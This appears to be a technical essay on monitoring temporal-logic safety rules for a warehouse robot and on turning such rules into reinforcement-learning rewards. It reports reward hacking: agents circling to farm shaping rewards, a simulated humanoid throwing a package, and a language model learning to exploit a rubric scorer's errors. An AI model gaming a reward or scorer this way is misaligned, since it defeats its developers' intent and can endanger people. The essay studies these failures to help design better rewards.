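The remaining failures in version 3.3.10 are much less dangerous than the disagreements in earlier versions, because the program stops with an error message and the engineer at least knows that something is wrong.

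Tauriainen and Heljanko also tested each translator against itself. From any state, some path must satisfy either a formula or its negation, so a translator whose results rule out both must contain an error. Version 3.3.7 failed this check only 125 times, so a developer with no second translator for comparison would have missed most of the faults.

Formulas that engineers write seem to cause less trouble than random ones. Duret-Lutz's *Manipulating LTL formulas using Spot 1.0* introduced ltlcross, a tool that automates such comparisons. LRDE's *Spot 1.0 benchmarks*, from December 2012, report a run of it on 92 formulas from the literature and their negations, with 13 translator set-ups. In roughly 2,400 translations, a translator called Modella produced one wrong automaton, and another called Wring failed three times to produce a correct one. The formula Modella got wrong was an intricate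 combination of conditions that hold infinitely often or from some point on forever, which is not much like the aisle rule.

The tools varied in quality, though. Rozier and Vardi (2010), in *LTL satisfiability checking*, tested nearly every public LTL translator and concluded that most were research prototypes, not fit for industrial use. Spot, the library that includes ltlcross, is still under development. Duret-Lutz (2025), in *Growing an ω-Automaton Library*, lists a tool similar to ltlcross that compares programs that process automata.

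These tests cover only the first step of the construction, and they were designed for programs where infinite traces matter. Some of the faults they report would not affect a monitor. For example, if a translator gave the strong aisle formula the accepting states of the weak one, differential testing would report an error, but the finished monitor would still be correct.

Later steps can also introduce faults. A monitor based on formula progression has to simplify the formula after each event, and Amjad and colleagues show that its verdicts are complete only if the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true or always false. For example, "a holds next, or a does not hold next" is always true, but an ordinary simplifier would not detect this until one event had passed, so the monitor would give the correct verdict late.

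NASA's route from FRET through Ogma to C code involves several more conversions. Engineers could test the whole route the same way, by feeding random traces to the finished C program and comparing its verdicts with a direct evaluation of the formula. The test would still assume that "enters", "stopped" and "clear" have the right values in those traces.

### What the sensors miss

In the warehouse, these values come from grounding. AIT's *Runtime Monitoring*, a guide to the technique, advises that the monitor must be able to observe every signal in the formal requirement. Somebody must also decide which readings make a basic fact true. If "stopped" means a wheel speed below 5 centimetres per second, a robot moving at 4 centimetres per second counts as stopped, even though it travels 2.4 metres in a minute.

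The sampling rate also matters. Suppose a person crosses the aisle in 0.4 seconds and a floor sensor takes one reading a second. If the person arrives at a random time, the sensor has a 40% chance of taking a reading during the crossing. In the other 60% of cases, every reading shows an empty aisle. The robot may have nearly hit the person, but the verdict is still "?", as it would be if nobody had crossed. The last column below assumes that the sensor also misses a person in one reading out of ten, independently each time.

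| Time between readings | Readings during the crossing | Crossing detected, perfect sensor | Crossing detected, 10% of readings miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 0 or 1 | 40% | 36% |
| 0.5 seconds | 0 or 1 | 80% | 72% |
| 0.2 seconds | 2 | 100% | 99% |

Faster readings solve this problem but expose another, because the aisle formulas still allow the robot no time to stop. Suppose a person walks in and stays, and the robot stops half a second later. With one reading a second, the monitor reports a violation about half the time, when the first reading after the person enters comes before the robot has stopped. With ten readings a second, it reports one every time. A team that switched to a faster sensor could easily conclude that the robot had got worse.

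A monitor can miss a violation even when each sensor works properly, if one sensor lags behind another. For example, a light barrier at the entrance might supply "enters", while floor sensors that lag by half a second supply "clear". When someone walks in, the data show an entry and a clear aisle at the same moment. Under both formulas, the obligation to stop counts as fulfilled at once, and the monitor stays idle. By the time the floor sensors register the person, "enters" is no longer true, so the robot can drive straight at them without the monitor reporting a violation.

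In *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*, Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018) describe related problems in systems spread over several computers. Without a shared clock, it can be impossible to tell which of two events came first. They add that most research on monitoring such systems assumes that no message gets lost, corrupted, duplicated or reordered.

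Some newer systems, such as RM-VLM, use a model that reads images to judge basic facts. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second, and the model mistakes an occupied aisle for an empty one in 0.1% of them. If a person stays for a minute, the chance of at least one such mistake in 600 pictures is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. Real mistakes tend to come in bursts, for instance in bad light, so they would probably occur on fewer occasions but last longer. A single mistake sends the monitor from "waiting" back to "idle". If "enters" comes from the light barrier, the monitor then ignores the person until they leave and come in again. If the camera supplies "enters" too, the next correct picture counts as a new entry and the monitor recovers. The monitor cannot recover from the opposite mistake, because a single picture in which a waiting robot seems to move produces a final verdict of false.

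A more cautious monitor would take the uncertainty into account. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines verdicts relative to an observer who sees only part of what happens. The monitor reports true or false only if the observations so far determine the answer. But if the model might be wrong about any picture, the observations never fully determine the answer, and a monitor that required certainty would report "?" forever. Somebody has to choose how confident the model must be before a picture counts, and the manager's sentence doesn't indicate what that threshold should be.

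## What a reward can preserve of a formula

A monitor for the strong aisle formula gives the same verdicts as one for the weak formula, so a translator who picks the wrong "until" does not change the monitoring results. The mistake can matter in training, because a reward may depend on the part of the formula that no monitor can check.

Most results on this step use a Markov decision process to model the world. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For the warehouse robot, a state might record where the robot is, how fast it is moving and who is in the aisle. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on what has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, nobody knows the probabilities in advance, so the learner can only try actions and see what follows.

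We can then score a policy by its expected total reward, usually discounted by the factor γ, or by the probability that a run of the policy satisfies the formula. A good translation from formula to reward should at least ensure that the same policy is best by both scores.

### From formula to reward

When software runs the formula's automaton alongside the environment, each state becomes a pair of an environment state and an automaton state, such as "robot beside shelf 4, person in the aisle" and "waiting". The learner observes both, so it doesn't need to remember the past. This works without knowing the environment's transition probabilities, because the automaton updates after each step the robot takes.

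Adding rewards to the automaton's transitions turns it into a reward machine. Its state serves as memory, so the same action can receive different rewards depending on what happened earlier.

Converting a formula to a reward is simplest when every run ends. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the run satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected reward then equals its probability of satisfying the formula, so a policy that satisfies it in 87% of episodes has an expected reward of 0.87.

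An exact conversion also carries any mistake in the formula into the reward. Suppose an episode is one shift, and the robot receives a reward of 1 at the end if the shift satisfied the aisle formula. It also receives 0.2 for a delivery that it can make in time only if it drives on now. Someone has been standing in the aisle for ten minutes and has a 10% chance of leaving before the shift ends.

| Formula behind the reward | Expected reward for waiting | Expected reward for driving on |
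| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak until | 1 | 0.2 |
| Strong until | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Under the strong formula, the shift will probably count as a failure whatever the robot does, so the robot has little to lose by delivering the goods. It learns to drive at the person. The fault lies in one letter of the formula, and the monitor had shown no sign of it.

### Optimality-preserving translations

Alur and colleagues define what a designer can reasonably ask of a translation from a formula to a reward. The translation is a computable procedure that receives the states, the actions, the starting state, the formula and the labels, which specify the basic facts that hold in each state. It preserves optimality if every policy that is best under the resulting reward is also best under the formula, for every possible set of transition probabilities. The procedure cannot use these probabilities because the designer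 doesn't know them.

The condition applies in only one direction, so if two policies are equally likely to satisfy the formula, the reward may still favour the faster one. It also covers only the top of the ranking, so a reward can meet the condition and still rank the second-best policy last.

### Why discounting gets in the way

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the loading bay and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.95. A careful route succeeds 90% of the time and takes 30 steps, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.95³⁰, or 0.19. A quick route succeeds 50% of the time after a single step, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.48. The careful route is more likely to satisfy the formula "eventually at the bay", but the quick route has the higher expected discounted reward.

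Raising the discount factor helps, but a long enough careful route still scores below the quick route. The last column gives the length at which this starts.

| Discount factor | Careful route, 30 steps | Quick route, 1 step | Careful route loses from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 60 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 589 steps |

Discounting can even make it optimal never to reach the goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and the goal at the far end. Staying at the start costs 1 per step forever, while the five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Without discounting, the trip has a total cost of 15 and staying has an infinite cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying costs 10 and the trip costs about 11.4, so the lowest-cost plan is to stay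 at the start.

Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of discounted reward avoids the problem in general, even for a formula as simple as "eventually b". In essence, their proof considers a robot that can take a ramp straight to its goal or wait at a door that may be jammed. If the ramp always works and the door never opens, a usable reward must score the ramp higher by some margin. Discounting makes everything after a certain number of steps worth less than half that margin.

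Now suppose the door can open, but with so small a chance at each step that it almost certainly stays shut until discounting has made later rewards negligible. Suppose also that the ramp very occasionally fails. Waiting is now the best policy under the formula because it eventually reaches the goal with certainty, but its discounted reward has hardly changed and the ramp still scores higher. Whatever discount factor the designer picks, the same thing happens if the door's chance of opening is small enough. Letting the reward depend on the whole run doesn't help, and Alur and colleagues add that the proof is easy to adapt to rules about what must always hold.

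In this story, though, the manager would probably prefer the behavior the reward produces. A robot that waits at a door for a year to avoid a one-in-a-million failure on the ramp satisfies "eventually" but is useless to the manager. The theorem shows that the reward departs from the formula, and when the formula omits a deadline, that departure can bring the robot's behavior closer to the intent. The departure is harder to defend in the two-route example, because few managers would accept a 50% failure rate to save 29 steps.

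For any particular warehouse, some discount factor is high enough. One method that Alur and colleagues review uses two discount factors, one for accepting states and one for all others, and the policy that maximizes the reward is the right one once both factors are close enough to 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly finds that, for tasks with a pass-or-fail check at the end, a reward with a factor close enough to 1 ranks policies by their success rate first and uses the length of the successful runs only to break ties. But "close enough" depends on the unknown probabilities, so in practice people choose a large default. They can't choose an extremely large one, because most learning algorithms become slow and unstable as the factor approaches 1, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular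 and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025).

A known limit on episode length removes the uncertainty. If all episodes last equally long, discounting multiplies every final reward by the same number, so the ranking does not change. If episodes can end early, discounting favours early success. Adalat and colleagues also analyse this case. A success within H steps earns at least γᴴ, so if γᴴ is at least 0.99, no policy's score is more than one percentage point below its true success rate. For episodes of up to 300 steps, this requires a discount factor of about 0.99997.

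### Average rewards

A designer can use the average reward per step over an endless run instead of discounting. For "eventually at the bay", the machine gives a reward of 0 at each step until the robot arrives and 1 at every step afterwards. The average over a successful run tends to 1 however late the robot arrives, and the average over a failed run is 0. The careful route therefore scores 0.9 and the quick one 0.5, which are their success rates. For the weak aisle formula, the machine can reuse the monitor's three states and give 1 per step in "idle" and "waiting" and 0 after a violation.

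Formulas that require something to happen again and again are harder to preserve in a reward. Alur and colleagues show that a machine whose only input is the basic facts can't preserve "b is true infinitely often". A run in which b occurs very rarely satisfies that formula just as well as one in which it occurs constantly, but it gets a lower average reward. In some environments, the policy with the highest average reward therefore aims for frequent b and sometimes fails to satisfy the formula, although a policy with rare b would never fail. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for the particular states and actions could do better.

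Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that every LTL formula has an optimality-preserving translation to average rewards, provided the reward comes from a machine with memory.

The example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once shows why a reward may need memory. The car can stay where it is, or drive to the station and back. Under any reward that depends only on the current move, a policy that makes one trip and then stays put forever has the same long-run average as a policy that never moves, because a single trip doesn't affect an average over infinitely many steps. A reward machine that counts visits can distinguish the two policies by giving a reward of 1 per step after exactly one visit and 0 otherwise.

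Their general machine tracks the automaton's state and every transition seen so far, and uses them to identify loops in which the robot could stay forever and satisfy the formula. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot follows one fixed choice of actions through such a loop. If the robot departs from that choice, the reward stops until a new transition is seen. Without the fixed choice, the robot might stay in one part of the loop and still receive full reward without ever visiting the state that the formula requires.

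The translation also preserves near-optimality. A policy within 1% of the highest average reward is within one percentage point of the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The definition doesn't require this, but it is valuable because learners seldom find the exact optimum.

However, the machine is very large because it needs a separate memory state for every set of transitions that might have occurred so far. With 20 conceivable transitions, there are about a million sets. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, a machine about the size of the automaton is enough. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and that the learner can observe all of them, and neither condition holds for a warehouse robot with a camera.

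Most methods restart the environment after every episode, which suits a simulator better than a working warehouse. Kazemi and colleagues' translation to average rewards needs no restarts, provided the robot can get from any state to any other. It covers only specifications that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as "return to the charger again and again", so it excludes the aisle rule. Putting "eventually" in front of the rule would make it eligible, but the new formula would mean "from some point on, the robot obeys the rule", which allows any finite number of violations first.

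### No deadline for learning

Even with a correct reward, the robot has to find the best policy by trial and error. For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Once we choose how close to optimal the policy should be, and with what confidence, we can calculate a limit on how many times the algorithm will propose a worse one. The limit depends on the number of states and actions but not on the unknown probabilities.

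Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for safety formulas, which require something to hold at every step. Suppose the robot can keep working in aisle A or move to aisle B for good. One aisle is perfectly safe, and each trip in the other has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. An accident in the dangerous aisle is certain over an endless run, so one choice satisfies "always safe" with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. But after 1,000 trips in the dangerous aisle, there is still a 99.9% chance that the robot has seen no accident. In that case its experience is the same in both aisles, and it has no basis for choosing. More trips would help with this pair, but for any number of trips there is another pair whose risk is too small for the robot to reliably detect.

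The same example shows that a tiny change in the probabilities can turn a perfect policy into a worthless one. This can't happen with discounted rewards, because a small change in the probabilities changes a policy's score only slightly. Alur and colleagues conclude that no step-by-step conversion of safety formulas to discounted rewards can guarantee that near-best policies stay near-best.

No single discount factor works for every environment, so Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems with factors that increase towards 1. They show that from some point on, the resulting policies are optimal for the average reward, but they don't establish when that point is reached.

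Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, do not use a reward. Their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2, gathers enough runs to be confident if that assumption holds, and computes a policy. It then repeats the process with 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The assumed minimum eventually becomes low enough to be correct, and after some finite stage every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

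The bound on when this must happen is very cautious. For a toy environment with 10 states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the bound is about stage 193. On nine standard benchmarks, it happened at a median of stage 2. But in one of these, the algorithm's estimates of the success rate started to converge only around stage 16, so a person watching the training would have had a perfect policy for 14 stages without being able to confirm it.

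### Adding hints without changing the goal

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long run gives the learner little guidance, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a well-known failure of this approach. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

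Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, found a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

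[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The second bracket, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), which cancels the +γΦ(s₁) in the first. Every later potential except the last cancels in the same way, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the final state has potential 0, this is −Φ(s₀). Every policy starts in the same state, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount. A cyclist who rides in a circle loses on the far side the reward they gained on the near side.

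The whole ranking therefore stays the same, which is more than preserving optimality requires. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment, so a designer who uses a different form has to know something about the environment that makes the bonus harmless. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), for example, notes that the rewards its language models generate do not have the safe form and lack its guarantee.

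The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if that policy is the wrong one, so shaping can't correct an error that discounting introduced when the formula was translated into a reward. If the starting state in the two-route example has potential −0.3, shaping raises the value of the careful route from 0.19 to 0.49 and that of the quick route from 0.48 to 0.78, and the robot still takes the quick one.

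Later work has extended the result. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) lists versions for potentials that change over time and for episodes of limited length. It also reports that one method for converting other bonuses into potential-based form, which was meant to preserve the best policy, turned out to change it. Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, whereas many current systems revise their hints during training. It is still unresolved how fast they can do this without making the learner unstable.

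### What the theorems take for granted

All of these results compare finished policies, but a robot acts on unfinished ones during training. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid with a strip of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the episode. Their potential was 0 wherever an episode ends, including in the lava, as the theorem requires, and negative everywhere else. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12.

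Over a whole episode the bonuses cancel, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent new to the task learns from single steps, and with a potential based on straight-line distance, agents died in the lava more than twice as often early in training. A potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning. If the warehouse robot's episodes end when it hits something, a designer who rewards progress this way would reward it for collisions until it learned to avoid them, which may be acceptable in a simulator.

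The theorems show that the translation preserves optimality, but this also doesn't help when the formula requires something impossible. The aisle formulas leave no time to stop, so anyone who steps in front of a moving robot causes a violation, whatever the robot does next. Before the first violation, the best policy is therefore never to move in an aisle that someone might enter. After it, the average-reward machine for the weak formula gives a reward of 0 forever, so the robot has no further reason to stop for anyone.

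A designer could send the machine back to "idle" after each violation, so that every violation lowers the reward. This would probably produce a better robot, but the reward would then measure how often the robot breaks the rule, whereas the formula is about whether it ever does.

Finally, the definition of an optimality-preserving translation takes the labels as given. The trained policy maximises the probability that the labels satisfy the formula, which differs from the intended goal if the labels are wrongly grounded. If "stopped" covers very low wheel speeds, a monitor fails to flag a robot that happens to creep past someone. If the robot is also rewarded for deliveries, training with the same rule encourages it to creep, because it can make progress on a delivery while still being labelled as stopped.

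## Shaped rewards written by experts and by language models

Designers write most reward functions without starting from a formula. They decide which events matter, give each one a number, train the system and change the numbers until the behaviour looks right. Some of the numbers serve only to speed up learning, and a reward that includes them is called a shaped reward. Potential-based bonuses would leave the best policy unchanged, but designers mostly write whatever seems sensible, and the best policy under the resulting reward may well break the requirement.

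### Putting a price on the aisle rule

Suppose an engineer skips the formula and gives the warehouse robot 10 points for a delivery, minus 1 point for each step it moves while the aisle is occupied. The discount factor is 0.95. The aisle takes three steps to cross, and the person inside will stay for another 20 steps. If the robot drives through, it loses a point at each of steps 0, 1 and 2 and gets the 10 points at step 3. If it waits, it loses nothing and gets the 10 points at step 23.

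- driving through: 10 × 0.95³ − (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 8.57 − 2.85 = 5.72
- waiting: 10 × 0.95²³ = 3.07

The best policy is therefore to drive at the person, and a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner.

With a penalty of p, driving through is worth 8.57 − 2.85p. This equals 3.07, the value of waiting 20 steps, when p is about 1.93, so any larger penalty makes a 20-step wait the better choice. The longer the person stays, the less the delayed delivery is worth, and if they never leave, waiting is worth nothing. To make the robot wait however long it takes, the penalty must make driving through worth less than zero, which requires p to be above 8.57 / 2.85, or about 3.01.

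| The person stays for | Value of waiting | Waiting wins if the penalty is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 steps | 6.63 | 0.68 |
| 10 steps | 5.13 | 1.21 |
| 20 steps | 3.07 | 1.93 |
| 50 steps | 0.66 | 2.77 |
| forever | 0 | 3.01 |

With the original penalty of 1, a robot that can predict how long people stay would wait for anyone who leaves within seven steps and drive at everyone else. It will look safe if the engineer tests it with colleagues who walk quickly through the aisle.

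Even the 3.01 figure is specific to this aisle. If the robot needs only one step to get through, it incurs the penalty once and delivers sooner, so the penalty would have to exceed 9.5 to deter it. The penalty needed also depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, the original penalty of 1 is enough to make the robot wait 20 steps, because waiting is then worth 7.94 and driving through is worth 6.73.

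If the penalty is very large, the best policy can be never to enter an aisle. Suppose the penalty is 1,000, the robot needs one step to stop, and there is a 1% chance that someone walks in during a crossing. The expected penalty is then at least 9 points per crossing, which is more than the delivery is worth.

### How experts write rewards

Experts mostly find numbers like these by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 of them (92%) had refined their latest one that way. Eighteen had judged it by watching the trained system. Seven had changed the reward to close a loophole they saw the system exploit.

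To study the consequences, Booth and colleagues used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for all others expresses the task exactly.

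They first trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each experience alters the agent's estimates, gave 0.11. One reward function averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger over a whole training run at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 at 0.99. Comparing four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions gave taus between −0.08 and 0.25.

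A new discount factor can change which policy is best, as it does in the aisle, so some change in the ranking of reward functions is expected. Changing the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, so any change in the ranking must then come from the learning process. Some of the reordering is probably due to chance, because each function had only 10 training runs. But when the researchers compared the top functions again with 1,000 runs each, 16 of 18 differences were statistically significant.

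Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They call the participants experts, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning, but 29 of the 30 were students, including seven undergraduates. Although any of the available algorithms could learn from the exact reward, 97% of the participants used a shaped one instead.

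To check the submitted rewards, the researchers computed the best policy for each one and compared its score with that of the best policy for the real task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward whose best policy was not the best one for the real task, at least in that layout. The test was fair because the participants knew that the layout would vary.

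The overfitting result, 68%, needs more caution. It covers the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. For 15 of them, a reward they had discarded beat their final choice with at least one of the three standard algorithms the researchers tested. The required margin was only 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode, and testing several discarded rewards with three algorithms gives many chances to exceed it. A participant might also have chosen correctly for the algorithm they were using. But some of the gaps were far too large to dismiss. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

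### Scoring moments instead of runs

The comments participants made aloud as they worked suggest a cause. Most (83%) ranked the four situations by how good each one is and assigned numbers to match. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being hungry but not thirsty (0.3) is better than being thirsty but not hungry (−0.35). The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

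The ranking is plausible for any single moment, but rewards add up over time. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 at nearly every step. To earn the full 1 point, it has to walk to the food. The food can be nine steps away on the smaller grid, and from that distance the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it gets thirsty.

The engineer's reward for the aisle has the same flaw. Moving while someone is in the aisle scores lower than standing still, and delivering scores higher than either, so each number looks right by itself. The mistake appears only in the total reward for a whole run.

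Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and knowing this did not always help. One of them remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

A check on whole runs would catch such mistakes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone who knows the task picks the better run in each of many pairs, and software checks which run in each pair gets the higher total reward. If there are no ties, the score is agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. In the aisle example, the engineer could find the mistake with one pair, without training anything. The manager prefers the run in which the robot waits, but the reward gives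 that run 3.07 points and gives driving through 5.72.

The score also seems to help people who can already see the total rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for a simulated moon lander. All of them could see the total reward for both runs in each pair, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, versus 20% for the other five. The groups are tiny, and the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Tuning was also slow, with participants changing the weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it.

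### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write a reward function from a task description in one attempt, and published failure rates depend heavily on what counts as failure. The most lenient test is whether the trained agent completes the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* applied this test to rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in a set of grid-world puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent succeeded 2.3% of the time with no shaping, 58.3% with Haiku's rewards and 100% with a hand-written reward.

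The 58.3% is an average across Haiku's rewards, some of which worked nearly every time and others hardly ever. An estimated 96% of the variation came from which reward the model wrote, and very little from luck in training. One reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. As with the human experts, a step forward looks good at any single moment. In another puzzle, which involves crossing a strip of lava, Haiku's shaping lowered the success rate from 64% to 38%.

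Warnings about common mistakes helped a lot. In a third puzzle, success rose from 31% to 87% when Haiku could revise its reward after short training runs, given a list of common mistakes and a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. Success was 71% with the list and the raw results but no diagnosis, and only 12% with the raw results alone. When Haiku, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got the same warnings before their first attempt, revision no longer had a clear advantage for any of them.

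A common alternative is to generate many rewards and keep the best. Eureka, a system from 2023, trains an agent on each candidate and has the language model improve on the most successful one. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a candidate can fail in tasks for simulated robot hands. In one task, the language model rewarded open scissors, and the hand held them slightly open to keep collecting points. In the other, it rewarded a pot's upward speed, a signal so noisy that learning collapsed. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average candidate fails, so finding a good one takes several runs.

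A reward search that selects only for task completion can produce behaviour that violates the instruction. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, used Eureka with GPT-5 to write rewards for a simulated humanoid that had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The humanoid threw the package. The search could not correct this because it received only numbers such as the success rate, and a throw that reached the target counted as a success. Lee and colleagues then had GPT-5 watch videos of the trained agents and revise the reward, which led to proper pushing. On four humanoid tasks, success rates were similar to Eureka's, but GPT-4.1, an older model, judged from five videos per agent that the behaviour followed the instructions more closely. Language models therefore both guided the revisions and evaluated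 the results.

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, more directly measured this gap between completing a task and following instructions. They had GPT-4o, by now an old model, write 24 rewards for each setting from a task description and extra instructions, such as delivering all supplies of one type before switching to another. They discarded rewards whose agents failed the task, then counted how many of the remaining agents followed the instructions perfectly, according to hand-written scoring rules.

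| Task | Ordinary rewards | Separate rewards for choosing and doing subtasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69% |
| Move food to a sink | 0% | 62.5% |
| Prepare a salad | 10% | 93% |

In the first two tasks, an ordinary reward cannot fully express the instructions because it depends only on the current state and action, and the right choice depends on what the agent delivered last. The second kind of reward takes the previous subtask as an input. But an ordinary reward could have expressed the salad instruction, which concerned the order of chopping, and only one candidate did so correctly. The aisle rule needs no memory of earlier events as long as "clear" means that nobody is there. If it meant that the person who triggered the stop had left, the reward would need a record of who that person was.

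The newest of these tests uses Gemini 3 and involves no training. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, started from six known reward functions for simulators of a pandemic, a diabetes patient and motorway traffic. A language model described each function in words twice, once as a careful client might and once in great detail after reading the code. Gemini then wrote a reward from each description, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measured how well the new reward's ranking of 500 runs matched the original's. They also tried an indirect method, in which language models agree on what to measure and then judge pairs of imaginary outcomes against the description, and software fits the reward's weights to those judgements. The table shows four of the six objectives.

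| Objective | Direct, client's description | Direct, detailed description | Indirect, client's description | Indirect, detailed description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic: high average speed | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Diabetes: low cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic: strict, steady rules | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes: low health risks | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

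A score of 0.21 means the reward ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The detailed description helped surprisingly little, which suggests that Gemini lost much of the meaning when it turned the words into numbers. The indirect method recovered most of that meaning for the diabetes patient, perhaps because comparing two outcomes is easier than choosing weights.

Neither method scored above 0.5 on the two remaining objectives. One balances traffic speed against safe distances, and the other balances lockdown strictness against infections. The aisle reward also balances speed against safety, so a model might get the penalty wrong even with a good description of the manager's priorities.

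### Rubric rewards

Many tasks that language models are trained to do, such as answering a medical question, have no simulator and no program that can check the answer. Developers increasingly train models on these tasks with rubrics, which are lists of written criteria, each with a weight. A second language model, the scorer, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The requirement therefore stays in ordinary language, and the scorer interprets it again for every answer.

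Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions using either a weak or a strong scorer. Three judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers, but their grades weren't used in training. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the scorer had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three judges rejected.

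| Scorer | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits rejected by all judges during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | medicine | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | science | 5.5% | 19–28% |

The last two columns have different denominators, since the first counts all criteria and the second only new credits, which are more likely to be borderline. But the rise during training with the weak scorer is real, so an error rate measured beforehand is a poor guide to the errors that training will exploit. Training moves the model towards whatever the scorer credits, including what it credits by mistake, much as a robot learns to creep if slow movement counts as "stopped".

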